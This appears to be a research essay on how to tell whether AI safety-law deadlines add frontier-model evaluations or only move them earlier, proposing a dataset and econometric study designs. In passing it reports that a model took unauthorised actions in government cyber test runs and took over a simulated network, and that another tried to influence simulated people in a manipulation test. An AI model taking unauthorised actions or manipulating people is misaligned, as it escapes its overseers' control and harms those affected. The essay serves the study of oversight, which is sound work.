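A researcher needs a dated record of every evaluation to find out whether a deadline led to more testing, longer testing or only earlier testing. No public source has one. System cards report many results but seldom the dates of the testing, and databases built from published documents have the same gap. European regulators can already demand most of the missing information, but outsiders could not check much of it.

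### One row for each evaluation

The dataset would have one row per evaluation, meaning one tester examining one version of a model for one risk. If METR and AISI both test a model's hacking ability, they produce two rows. If METR then repeats its test on a newer version, it produces a third.

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 shows how much of a row the public can fill in. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them runs to more than 200 pages and includes a short section on METR's test of whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research.

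| Field | Entry for METR's test |
|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic |
| Model version | Claude Mythos 5.1, exact version unclear |
| Risk tested | Automation of AI research and development |
| Tester | METR |
| Start and end dates | Missing; access lasted 10 business days |
| Evaluator-days | Missing |
| Publication date | 1 September 2026 |
| Release date | 1 September 2026 (Fable 5.1 to everyone, Mythos 5.1 to vetted users) |
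| Access given | Use of the model with its reasoning visible, benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and one source METR could not disclose |
| Result | Probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks |
| Change made because of it | None reported |

The missing dates matter most for a study of deadlines. METR finished before the release, so it must have started its ten business days by 18 August. The card gives no earliest start date, so readers can't tell from it whether METR began before or after 2 August, when the European Commission gained the power to fine developers.

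The ten days also don't measure how much work METR did, since one person working full-time would have spent 10 evaluator-days on the test and three people would have spent 30. It is unclear which version METR tested. Anthropic says that results come from the final version unless it specifies otherwise, but also that it gives outside evaluators different versions to test.

The records would need to show what kinds of access outside evaluators had, not only whether they had access. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers are expected to offer them access to things such as the model's internal activity, its step-by-step reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Of these, Anthropic mentions only the reasoning when describing METR's access.

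The last field needs separate entries for "no change" and "unknown". Anthropic says outside evaluators contribute to its launch decisions, but it doesn't say what METR contributed to this one. METR's findings matched Anthropic's, so there may have been nothing to change.

Recording the date for which the developer originally planned each test, if there was one, would also help to separate added tests from moved ones. If a developer planned a test for November and ran it in July, the deadline probably moved it. If the test appears in no earlier plan, it is more likely to have been added.

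### What to count

A researcher counting evaluations could get very different totals from the same system card. Anthropic divides its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 into seven areas. Its overall capability score for the model combines 46 benchmarks, and it gave METR the scores of Mythos 5.1 and other Anthropic models on 212 benchmarks. METR's ten-day study counts as one evaluation.

Counting benchmarks can also make it look as if testing changed when it didn't. Anthropic used 97 benchmarks to calculate the same capability score for Mythos 5, which it had released about three months earlier. The drop from 97 to 46 isn't evidence that Anthropic tested less for danger, because the score summarises general ability.

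Besides the number of tests, researchers could count the risks covered, the evaluator-days or the decisions changed. One of these measures can rise while another falls. Suppose that before a new rule, a developer runs two expert studies, one of biological risk and one of cyber risk, and each takes 30 evaluator-days. The developer strengthens a safeguard because of the biology study. After the rule, it keeps the cyber study but replaces the biology study with 12 automated tests, which take half a day each and cover biology and three new risks.

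| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 2 | 13 |
| Risks covered | 2 | 5 |
| Evaluator-days | 60 | 36 |
| Decisions changed | 1 | 0 |

The number of tests has risen more than sixfold, but evaluator-days have fallen by 40%. Whether users are safer depends largely on whether the automated biology tests would have found the problem the experts found.

Evaluator-days are harder to inflate than the number of tests, which a developer can raise by splitting one test into several. But evaluator-days measure effort rather than what evaluators learned, and they fall when automation makes the same test faster.

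The measure closest to a safety rule's purpose is whether testing changes decisions. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that findings from government testers had earlier led Anthropic to change its defences. However, an excellent test of a safe model would change no decisions. It can also be hard to tell what caused a decision. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted a large training run on 28 August after setting stricter safety and security requirements. The restart has an exact date, but OpenAI had paused training because of a security incident, not a scheduled evaluation.

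The best main measure for a study of deadlines is probably how many of the four risks in the EU's Code someone had tested by the day of release, on the released version or one very close to it. Splitting one test into several can't raise this number. The measure also captures testing that moves from after release to before it, which is the most valuable kind of earlier testing.

A developer that already tests for all four risks can't improve its score on this measure, the same ceiling problem that affected the Western Australian vaccination study. The measure also counts a weak test as much as a strong one. For example, Anthropic's card includes tests related to all four risks, but Anthropic called its result on harmful manipulation inconclusive, partly because the model had tried to influence simulated people instead of real ones. Reporting evaluator-days alongside the main measure would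 help with both problems.

Researchers should choose their measure before they see the data. Otherwise they could pick whichever row of the table above supports the answer they prefer, as medical researchers can when they register a trial late.

### More testing or more publishing?

Outsiders see only the number of tests a developer publishes for a model, which depends on both how many it runs and what share of them it publishes. Suppose the number of published tests per model rises from 10 to 25 after a disclosure law. The developer may have run 30 tests both times and published a third of them before the law and five-sixths after it. It may have increased its testing from 30 to 75 and published a third both times. Or it may have cut its testing from 30 to 25 and published all of them after the law.

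SB 53 is meant to raise the share of tests that developers publish, so a count of published tests will probably exaggerate the law's effect on testing. The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so the share won't necessarily reach 100%.

A company can publish more evaluation results without doing more testing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes a web page where OpenAI began posting results for its models. OpenAI said that its system cards already included these evaluations and that it used them internally. A researcher who counted both the page and the cards would count some tests twice.

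Readers could also mistake a drop in disclosure for a drop in testing. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test material that had got into its training data. The change doesn't show whether Anthropic had stopped checking for the problem or only stopped publishing what it found.

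The tests with the greatest consequences may be the most likely to go unreported, because a developer that shelves a model doesn't need to publish a release report for it. A dataset built from system cards could therefore miss the tests that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which would make testing look less useful than it was. Anthropic also mentions two models that it has tested but doesn't plan to release publicly.

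Records of tests that an evaluator wanted to run but couldn't are even harder to find. The public learned from the press that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release. Ticong reports that AISI had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, and had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The dataset should include a row for each request that a developer refused or could not meet, with the reason. METR and AISI could supply this information, since they know which models they asked for and which they tested.

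### Several release dates and unchanged names

Many models don't have a single release date. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and OpenAI's alignment evaluation has to come before internal use, which starts even earlier.

The dataset needs the dates when each model was first used internally, given to partners and released to everyone. Otherwise, a company could appear to test earlier just by calling a later stage "the release". Suppose a company starts using a model internally on 1 June, gives it to partners on 1 July and releases it to everyone on 1 August. A test that finishes on 15 July comes before the public release but after partners have the model.

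Developers also change models without renaming them. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while changing the underlying model across ten documented releases. A test result recorded only under that name could come from any of several models.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined whether outsiders can match published safety tests to the models that companies provide. They scored nine developers that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions on topics such as version names, records of changes and links between tests and versions. Scores averaged 16.4 out of 37 points and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. They also used a shorter list of questions to assess seven companies that host other developers' models.

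Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and not for every result. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the safety report. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results.

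These scores measure disclosure, so they don't show how often companies change a model without announcing it. One author did the scoring from public material, though the other audited the evidence. Meta's score may be low partly because its service had a waiting list during some of the study.

Researchers could tell when two test results came from the same version of a model if developers published a hash beside each result. A hash is a code computed from a file's contents, and it changes whenever the contents do. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each model by a hash.

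Even an unchanged model can give misleading results if the software around it changes. Anthropic's safeguards sent some prompts for Fable 5 to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. The version field should therefore record the safeguards as well as the model.

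### What existing collections leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that is the closest thing to the proposed dataset. The platform brings together about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It matches different names for the same model and classifies each result at five levels, from a family of related benchmarks down to the scoring rule. If researchers always counted tests at the same level, a developer couldn't raise its total by splitting a benchmark into parts.

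The platform mostly shows how little developers and testers report. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test is missing. Only one party reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so results can rarely be checked against another party's. The platform also has a field for linking to a preregistered plan, which could help identify tests that a deadline moved, but the field is empty in every record. The collection grows whenever someone adds an old source, so its growth doesn't measure growth in testing.

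*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models for less than $3. Three AI models judged whether the documents covered each subject in detail, briefly or not at all, and the majority decided. This method finds missing documents cheaply but is a poor measure of testing, because a developer could raise its score without running any tests. Red-teaming results earn at most 1 point out of 100, while a description of the model's architecture earns up to 4.

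Meta scored about 80% in the *Atlas* but came last in *Silent Updates*, with 22%. Both scores can be right, because a developer can publish many documents without linking them to the version that customers use. A study could reach opposite conclusions about Meta depending on which score it used to measure transparency.

None of these collections records what a developer had promised to test. The dataset would therefore also need the version of the developer's safety framework that applied on the day of each test. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 framework texts from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Developers had published explanations for eight of those revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 64% of the 392 changes, readers could not tell from the explanation in which direction the commitment had changed. The explanations did not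 mention 30% of the 392 changes even in general terms.

In one such change, OpenAI dropped its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" and kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes in the new version didn't include this one. A researcher who used only the newer text would take the weaker promise as the baseline and miss the decline.

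Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to just under half. Grouping the changes by section of the document also lowers the strict estimate of unexplained changes, from 64% to 49%.

By the strict measure, 60% of changes went unexplained in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had any effect. AI models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu made the final decisions, so an independent human reader still needs to check the results. The study leaves out system cards, so it shows how promises changed but not which tests developers ran.

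### What regulators could collect in confidence

The EU's AI Office can already obtain much of what these sources lack. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the report that a signatory sends on each model must be unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. It must include:

- the versions of the model and how their risks and safeguards differ
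- all test results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had
- how the developer decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision

The developer must also date each update and explain what changed. For METR's test of Mythos 5.1, a report like this could give the exact version tested, the resources METR had and any effect the test had on the release. The list doesn't include each test's start and end dates or the date the developer had planned for it, but the AI Office could ask for them.

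The office would also have to ask about the baseline period, for which no such reports exist. Developers may still have computer logs and old schedules from 2023 and 2024, but those become harder to recover with time. The office would have to request records for shelved models separately.

California's Office of Emergency Services could ask for similar dates in the confidential summaries it receives about risks from internal use, but researchers might not be able to see them. SB 53 also exempts reports of safety incidents from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

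Confidential records would let a regulator measure the effect of a deadline, but outsiders would have to trust the regulator's result. If the AI Office announced that evaluator-days had risen by 30%, nobody else could check whether it had counted the same kinds of work in both years, or whether customers used the versions that were tested. The office also enforces the rules, so it has an interest in finding that they work.

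Outsiders already face this problem with some published evidence. METR used its undisclosed source to become more confident about the upper limit of Mythos 5.1's abilities, and readers can't judge how much its conclusion depends on that source. Zhu found a similar problem with Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU's Code. Anthropic lists the changes between the framework's four versions but has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check the list against the texts.

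The AI Office could let independent researchers recalculate its figures under a confidentiality agreement, and publish its definitions and totals for everyone else. But there are few developers, and if only two release models in a given month, each can subtract its own tests from the total and learn how many the other ran. Yearly totals would make that harder, but they would also hide whether developers had moved tests from November to July.

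## How could a study separate the two effects?

Even with complete records, a researcher would have to estimate how many tests developers would have run without a deadline. To do so, the researcher could look for unusual clusters of releases around a date, or compare developers that a law covers with developers it doesn't, one developer's covered models with its uncovered models, or risks that a law names with risks it omits. With any of these four designs, the researcher has to keep adding up the differences long after the deadline, and the small number of AI developers will make the answer imprecise.

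### Adding up the differences

Suppose a developer learns of a deadline six months ahead, so that it falls at the end of the second quarter. The table shows how much more or less testing the developer does each quarter than it would have done without the deadline.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in tests | +5 | +4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Running total, D | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

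The running total of extra tests peaks at nine and settles at three. Three of the nine were added tests, and the developer moved the other six forward from the next three quarters. This again assumes that it ran all three added tests by the deadline.

A researcher who stopped after two quarters would report nine added tests, three times the true number. One who looked only at quarters three to five would find a shortfall of six tests and might conclude that the law discourages testing. Averaging over all six quarters gives half an added test per quarter, which matches the true total but doesn't show the early rise or the later drop.

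Real estimates also contain errors, which accumulate as the researcher adds quarters together. If each quarterly difference has a standard error of 2 tests and the errors are independent, the total after two quarters has a standard error of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. The 95% confidence interval is about 3.5 to 14.5, so the rise is clear. After six quarters, the standard error is 2 × √6, or about 4.9. The interval around the lasting effect of three tests is then about −6.6 to 12.6, which includes zero, so the researcher can't tell whether any of the rise lasted.

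In *The surprising power of tax stimulus to the housing market*, Best and Kleven used a running total to study a British tax holiday. From September 2008 to the end of 2009, the government dropped a 1% tax on homes sold for between £125,000 and £175,000. During those 16 months, sales in that range were about 20% higher than in a neighbouring price range, with a spike in the last month. They were then about 8% lower for a year. The holiday therefore added about 3.2 months' worth of normal sales, and the slump offset about one month's worth, or 30% of the gain. The running total then stayed level for two years.

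That effect lasted much longer than the one from Cash for Clunkers, but a level total doesn't prove that the remaining 70% of sales were new. Best and Kleven point out that buyers may have brought some of them forward from far in the future.

### Clusters around a deadline

Economists developed clustering methods, usually called "bunching" methods, to study taxes. If many people report incomes just below the level where a higher tax begins, some of them have probably adjusted their incomes to avoid it. Kleven's *Bunching* (2016) reviews these methods and notes that they have spread to many other fields.

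To apply them to AI releases, a researcher would count releases in each month and set aside the months around the deadline. The remaining months show the usual pace, including any long-term growth, and a curve fitted to them predicts how many releases the omitted months would normally contain. The researcher then calculates two totals:

Excess before the deadline = actual releases − predicted releases

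Shortfall after the deadline = predicted releases − actual releases

Suppose the prediction is four releases a month, but developers release seven models in the month before the deadline and one in the month after. The excess and the shortfall are both three, which suggests that developers moved three releases earlier. If they had released none in the month after, the shortfall would be four, and one release would have been cancelled or postponed beyond the period studied.

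Studies of housing taxes show why both totals matter. Kopczuk and Munroe (2015), in *Mansion Tax*, studied taxes in New York and New Jersey that apply only above a certain sale price. More sales were missing above that price than piled up below it, so some buyers and sellers apparently gave up on a sale altogether. Tam (2018), in *Behavioural response to time notches in transaction tax*, found a similar effect in Hong Kong and Singapore, which taxed owners who resold a property soon after buying it. Sales clustered around the dates when the tax changed, but properties were still less likely to change hands a year after the tax had stopped applying to them. This suggests that the tax prevented some sales as well as delaying others.

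The method assumes that releases would have followed a smooth pattern without the deadline. A trade conference or a race between two companies could break that pattern, and so could chance. If releases arrive at random at an average of four a month, about 11% of months will have seven or more. A month that busy followed by a month with one release or none is much rarer, at about 1% of pairs of months, but releases don't arrive at random. A company that has just launched a major model is less likely to launch another the next month. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) shows that such dependence over time can bias clustering estimates, and finds that standard methods overestimated clustering among charities. Following each developer over time, as Marx recommends for such data, would help.

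A cluster of releases is also not direct evidence of testing, so the researcher has to repeat the calculation with the dates of the tests.

Looking for a jump in testing on the day of the deadline, as the Western Australian researchers looked for a jump between birth dates, would be simpler but could give biased results. Hausman and Rapson (2017) warn in *Regression Discontinuity in Time* that estimates based on the calendar can be biased if short-run and long-run effects differ, as they do whenever a deadline moves activity earlier.

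### Covered and uncovered developers

An event study repeats the difference-in-differences calculation for every period instead of making one comparison before and after a law. For AI testing, the equation could be:

Y(d,q) = a(d) + b(q) + β(q) × C(d) + e(d,q)

Y is the number of tests that developer d runs in quarter q. a(d) is that developer's usual level of testing, b(q) is any change that all developers share in that quarter, and e is random variation. C is 1 for a covered developer and 0 for an uncovered one. The researcher sets β to zero in a quarter before anyone expected the law. In every other quarter, β is the average extra testing by covered developers, and D is the running total of β.

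The design assumes that testing at covered and uncovered developers would have changed by the same amount without the law. If β is already rising before anyone has heard of the law, that assumption is probably wrong.

In *COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Vaccine Uptake*, Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues (2021) used an event study to estimate the effect of Canadian proof-of-vaccination rules. They compared the five provinces that announced a rule first with the five that announced one later. The two groups had similar trends before the announcements, and an announcement raised weekly first doses by an average of 66%. They also looked for later weeks in which vaccinations fell below the expected level, which would have been a sign that the announcements had moved vaccinations earlier, and found none.

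However, they could compare provinces for only about six weeks, because the comparison had to end before the later provinces announced their own rules. The estimate for the fourth week after an announcement depended entirely on Quebec, the first province to act. To study later weeks, they had to extend each province's own earlier trend, which requires stronger assumptions. An AI study could also lose its comparison group, because an uncovered company comes under the state laws once it crosses their compute and revenue thresholds.

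Keeping companies in the comparison group after a law covers them would distort the result if their testing then slumped. Suppose one developer came under a law last year and now runs three fewer tests per quarter than normal because it ran those tests early. A second developer has just come under the law and is running five more than normal. Comparing the two gives an effect of eight tests per quarter, although the true effect on the second developer is five. Karaivanov and colleagues avoided this error by comparing only with provinces that had not yet announced a rule.

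Uncovered AI developers are a poor match for covered ones, which is the most likely reason this design would fail. A start-up with one model and a small safety team will not respond to new dangers the way Google does.

### Models from the same developer

Comparing two models from the same company removes many of those differences, because the models share the same managers, budget and safety team. The calculation is:

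Effect = (C₁ − C₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

C is the average number of tests per covered model, and U is the average per uncovered model. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the law. To separate added tests from moved ones, the researcher would repeat the calculation for each quarter, multiply each result by the number of covered models, and add the products.

Anthropic looks like a good candidate for comparison, since most of its 2026 models fell below the state laws' compute threshold and its largest ones probably did not. Some of the smaller models also advanced the frontier, so models on either side of the threshold may be more alike than their compute suggests. But major AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Outsiders therefore can't easily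 tell which models are above the threshold, and a regulator would have to supply the figures.

The design assumes that the law doesn't change testing of uncovered models. A developer could easily break that assumption by moving testers from uncovered models to covered ones. Suppose the law leads it to increase tests per covered model from 20 to 26 and cut tests per uncovered model from 12 to 8. The formula gives an effect of 6 − (−4) = 10 tests, but the developer added only six tests to each covered model. If it instead adds six tests to every model, covered or not, the formula gives zero even though the law increased testing.

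Developers also choose how much compute to use, and one might keep a model just below 10²⁶ operations to avoid the law. A cluster of models just under the threshold would suggest this was happening. The threshold could also change. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵. If a state did so, many uncovered models would become covered, and developers might start testing them more before the change took effect.

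### Named and omitted risks

The laws in California, New York and Illinois name much the same catastrophic risks but leave out others, such as bias and privacy. A researcher could therefore compare different tests of the same model:

Effect = (N₁ − N₀) − (O₁ − O₀)

N is the number of tests for named risks, and O is the number for omitted risks. Both counts cover the same developer, model and release date, so none of these can explain a difference between N and O. As before, adding up the quarterly results shows how much of an increase lasts.

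The comparison needs two kinds of testing that would have changed by the same amount without the state laws. Bias is a doubtful choice, because Reuel and colleagues found that Meta had begun to report less about bias before those laws applied. Harmful manipulation may be better, because the EU's Code of Practice covers it along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the state laws don't name it. If testing for the other three risks increased and testing for manipulation did not, a state law would be a more likely cause than the Code.

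This design could still fail when new dangers appear. After Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network, developers had a strong reason to run more hacking tests whatever the law required. Lawmakers also tend to name risks that already worry experts, and developers would probably have tested more for those anyway. And if a developer makes room for more weapons tests by cutting manipulation tests, the formula exaggerates the effect, as it does when testers move between models.

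Researchers would also need to classify each test before looking at its date. The state laws exclude the risk that a model repeats information available elsewhere in much the same form. A test that asks a model for facts from a public chemistry textbook is therefore hard to count as a test for a named risk.

### What could distort the results

The most predictable threat to such a study is that developers prepare before the law takes effect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the legislature passed the first version in June 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A baseline from early 2026 would include tests that developers had already added or moved because of the law, so the study would underestimate the law's effect. Karaivanov and colleagues faced a similar choice of dates for Newfoundland and Labrador, where the premier announced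 a coming rule on 17 September 2021 and the government released the details on 7 October. They used the earlier date because people could have reacted to the first announcement.

An AI study should end its baseline by June 2025 for the same reason, though developers were already expecting the EU's testing duties to begin that August.

Companies also tend to comply worldwide. A developer normally sells the same model in Illinois and Texas, so comparing the two states would show no difference even if the Illinois law had doubled the developer's testing. The EU's rules affect American developers, so they can't serve as an uncovered group for European law. Uncovered companies may also copy covered ones, either because customers expect it or in anticipation of being covered soon. If a law led covered developers to add ten tests each and uncovered ones to add eight, the event study would find an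 effect of only two tests.

Developers can distort the average number of tests per model by changing a release date. Suppose a company plans to release four models after a deadline, with 10, 20, 30 and 40 tests, for an average of 25. If it releases the first model before the deadline instead, the average for the remaining three rises to 30, although the company hasn't run any extra tests. Best and Kleven had a related problem with buyers who switched between the taxed and untaxed price ranges, and they adjusted their estimates for it. An AI study can reduce the problem by counting all of a developer's tests by calendar quarter, including tests on models released early or never released.

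Overlapping laws make it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scopes of the Californian and New York laws as identical, apart from a few extra qualifications in New York's, so New York's law will cover almost no new developers when it takes effect. Illinois's first duties start on the same day and apply to the same group, so even perfect data could show only the combined effect of the New York and Illinois laws.

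If the laws had started on different days, a researcher could have tried to separate their effects, but the choice of method would still matter. *The Dynamic and Heterogeneous Effects of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates in the USA* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) studied states that announced separate mandates for health workers, teachers and state employees. The mandates for state employees appeared to reduce vaccination under a standard method, but to increase it under one that lets effects vary between states and over time.

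Testing also grows because models become more capable, and the most capable models mostly belong to covered developers. Suppose rising capability doubles testing everywhere, from 20 to 40 tests at a covered developer and from 10 to 20 at an uncovered one. Comparing the increases in the number of tests suggests that the law added 10 tests, while comparing the percentage increases suggests that it added none. Karaivanov and colleagues compared percentage changes, which would give the right answer here, but a percentage change can't be calculated for a developer that starts with no tests. A researcher could also compare models with similar scores on general ability tests, but there may be no uncovered model as capable as the best covered ones.

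### One covered developer among eight

With so few developers, even a large effect may be impossible to distinguish from chance. A common check is to calculate the effect for the developer the law covered, then repeat the calculation for each of the others as if the law had covered that one instead. The p-value is the share of all these results that are at least as large as the real one. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

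If the law covers one developer out of eight, there are eight ways to assign the "covered" label. The real assignment is one of them, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/8, or 0.125. That limit is the same whether the covered developer added ten more tests than anyone else or a thousand more. With only one covered developer, the study would need at least 19 others for comparison before the p-value could reach 0.05.

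With a second covered developer, the lowest possible p-value falls to 1/28, or about 0.036, because there are 28 ways to choose two developers out of eight. The study reaches that value only if the two covered developers show the largest effect of all 28 pairs.

Karaivanov and colleagues ran a version of this check with only ten provinces. They gave the five early provinces random announcement dates 5,000 times, and 2.88% of the resulting estimates were larger than the real one. They could create thousands of combinations because provinces could have announced their rules on many different dates. New York's law applies to all its covered developers from the same day, so an AI study can't vary the dates in the same way.

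Collecting more tests from each company doesn't solve the problem, because a single management decision may determine all of a developer's tests, even a thousand tests across twenty models. The p-value is also harder to interpret than in a randomized experiment, because the laws apply to developers based on their size.

### A study of three dates

Researchers could still learn something from the next three deadlines, especially if they publish their plan before they collect the data. If they chose their method after seeing the results, they could support either answer. Studies of the British tax holiday show how much the choice of method can matter. Best and Kleven found that the holiday raised sales by 20% and that most of the gain lasted. In *The Incidence of Transaction Taxes*, Besley, Meads and Surico (2014) estimated that it raised sales by about 8% and that most of the rise reversed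 soon afterwards.

The main outcome would be how many of the four risks in the EU's Code someone has tested on each model. Each risk would count once per model, on the date of the first test of the released version or a version very close to it. The researchers would calculate the difference from the comparison group each quarter and keep a running total. They would also record whether each test came before release.

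The study should follow developers for two years after each date. The slump in British home sales lasted about a year, and a second year would show whether the total had levelled off. The last results would therefore arrive at the end of 2029.

| Date | Result that favours added tests | Result that favours moved tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois | Covered developers' running total rises and stays higher through 2028 | The total rises around the date and falls back by the end of 2028 |
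| 2 August 2027, end of the EU's legacy period | Old models get tests that no earlier plan included, and newer models get as many as before | Developers had already planned to test the old models later |
| 1 January 2028, Illinois audits | Developers run more of their promised tests all year round | They run more before each audit and correspondingly fewer afterwards |

The first date will probably show little effect, because California's law already requires much the same. New York legislators acknowledged in their bill (New York State Senate, 2026) that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A large estimated effect would be a reason to check the comparison group before crediting the new laws, although it could also mean that some developers had not complied with California's law.

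To study the August 2027 deadline, researchers should list the old models now, before companies withdraw any. The same developers' old models that fall below the EU's threshold could serve as the comparison group. Since a developer can retire a model instead of testing it, the study has to record retirements separately. Suppose ten old models are untested when the study begins, and developers then test four, retire five and leave one on the market untested. A researcher who looked only at models still on the market would find that developers had tested four out of five, or 80%, when they had tested only 40% of the original ten.

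Retiring an untested model can protect people as much as testing it would, as long as its users don't switch to something worse. But companies retire old models anyway, so a deadline might only move a retirement from October 2027 to July. A study should compare the age of each retired model with the age at which its developer usually retires models.

For the 2028 audits, the study needs to measure instead the share of promised tests that a developer has completed by each release. A developer could raise that share by promising less, so researchers should use the promises in force before the governor signed the Illinois law in July 2026 and report any later changes separately. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Companies that first qualify after early October 2027 will therefore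 come under the duty later than the others and can serve as a comparison group until their own duty begins.

The Illinois law could also make tests easier to count without increasing their number. The Illinois General Assembly's bill text requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Researchers should count tests in older and newer reports the same way. If they counted the older ones by hand and the newer ones by computer, they might find more tests in the newer reports just because the computer missed fewer.

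The plan also needs a rule for interpreting the results. The researchers could first check that the running total had clearly risen above zero, and then subtract half of its peak from its final value. If the 95% confidence interval for this difference is entirely above zero, most of the increase lasted, and if it is entirely below zero, most of the increase came from moved tests. Any other result is inconclusive. In the six-quarter example, the final total of three is below half of the peak of nine, but with a standard error of 2 tests per quarter the result would be inconclusive.

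Because only a few developers are covered, a study of any one of the three dates would probably be inconclusive. Combining the dates would help less than it seems, because mostly the same companies face all three.
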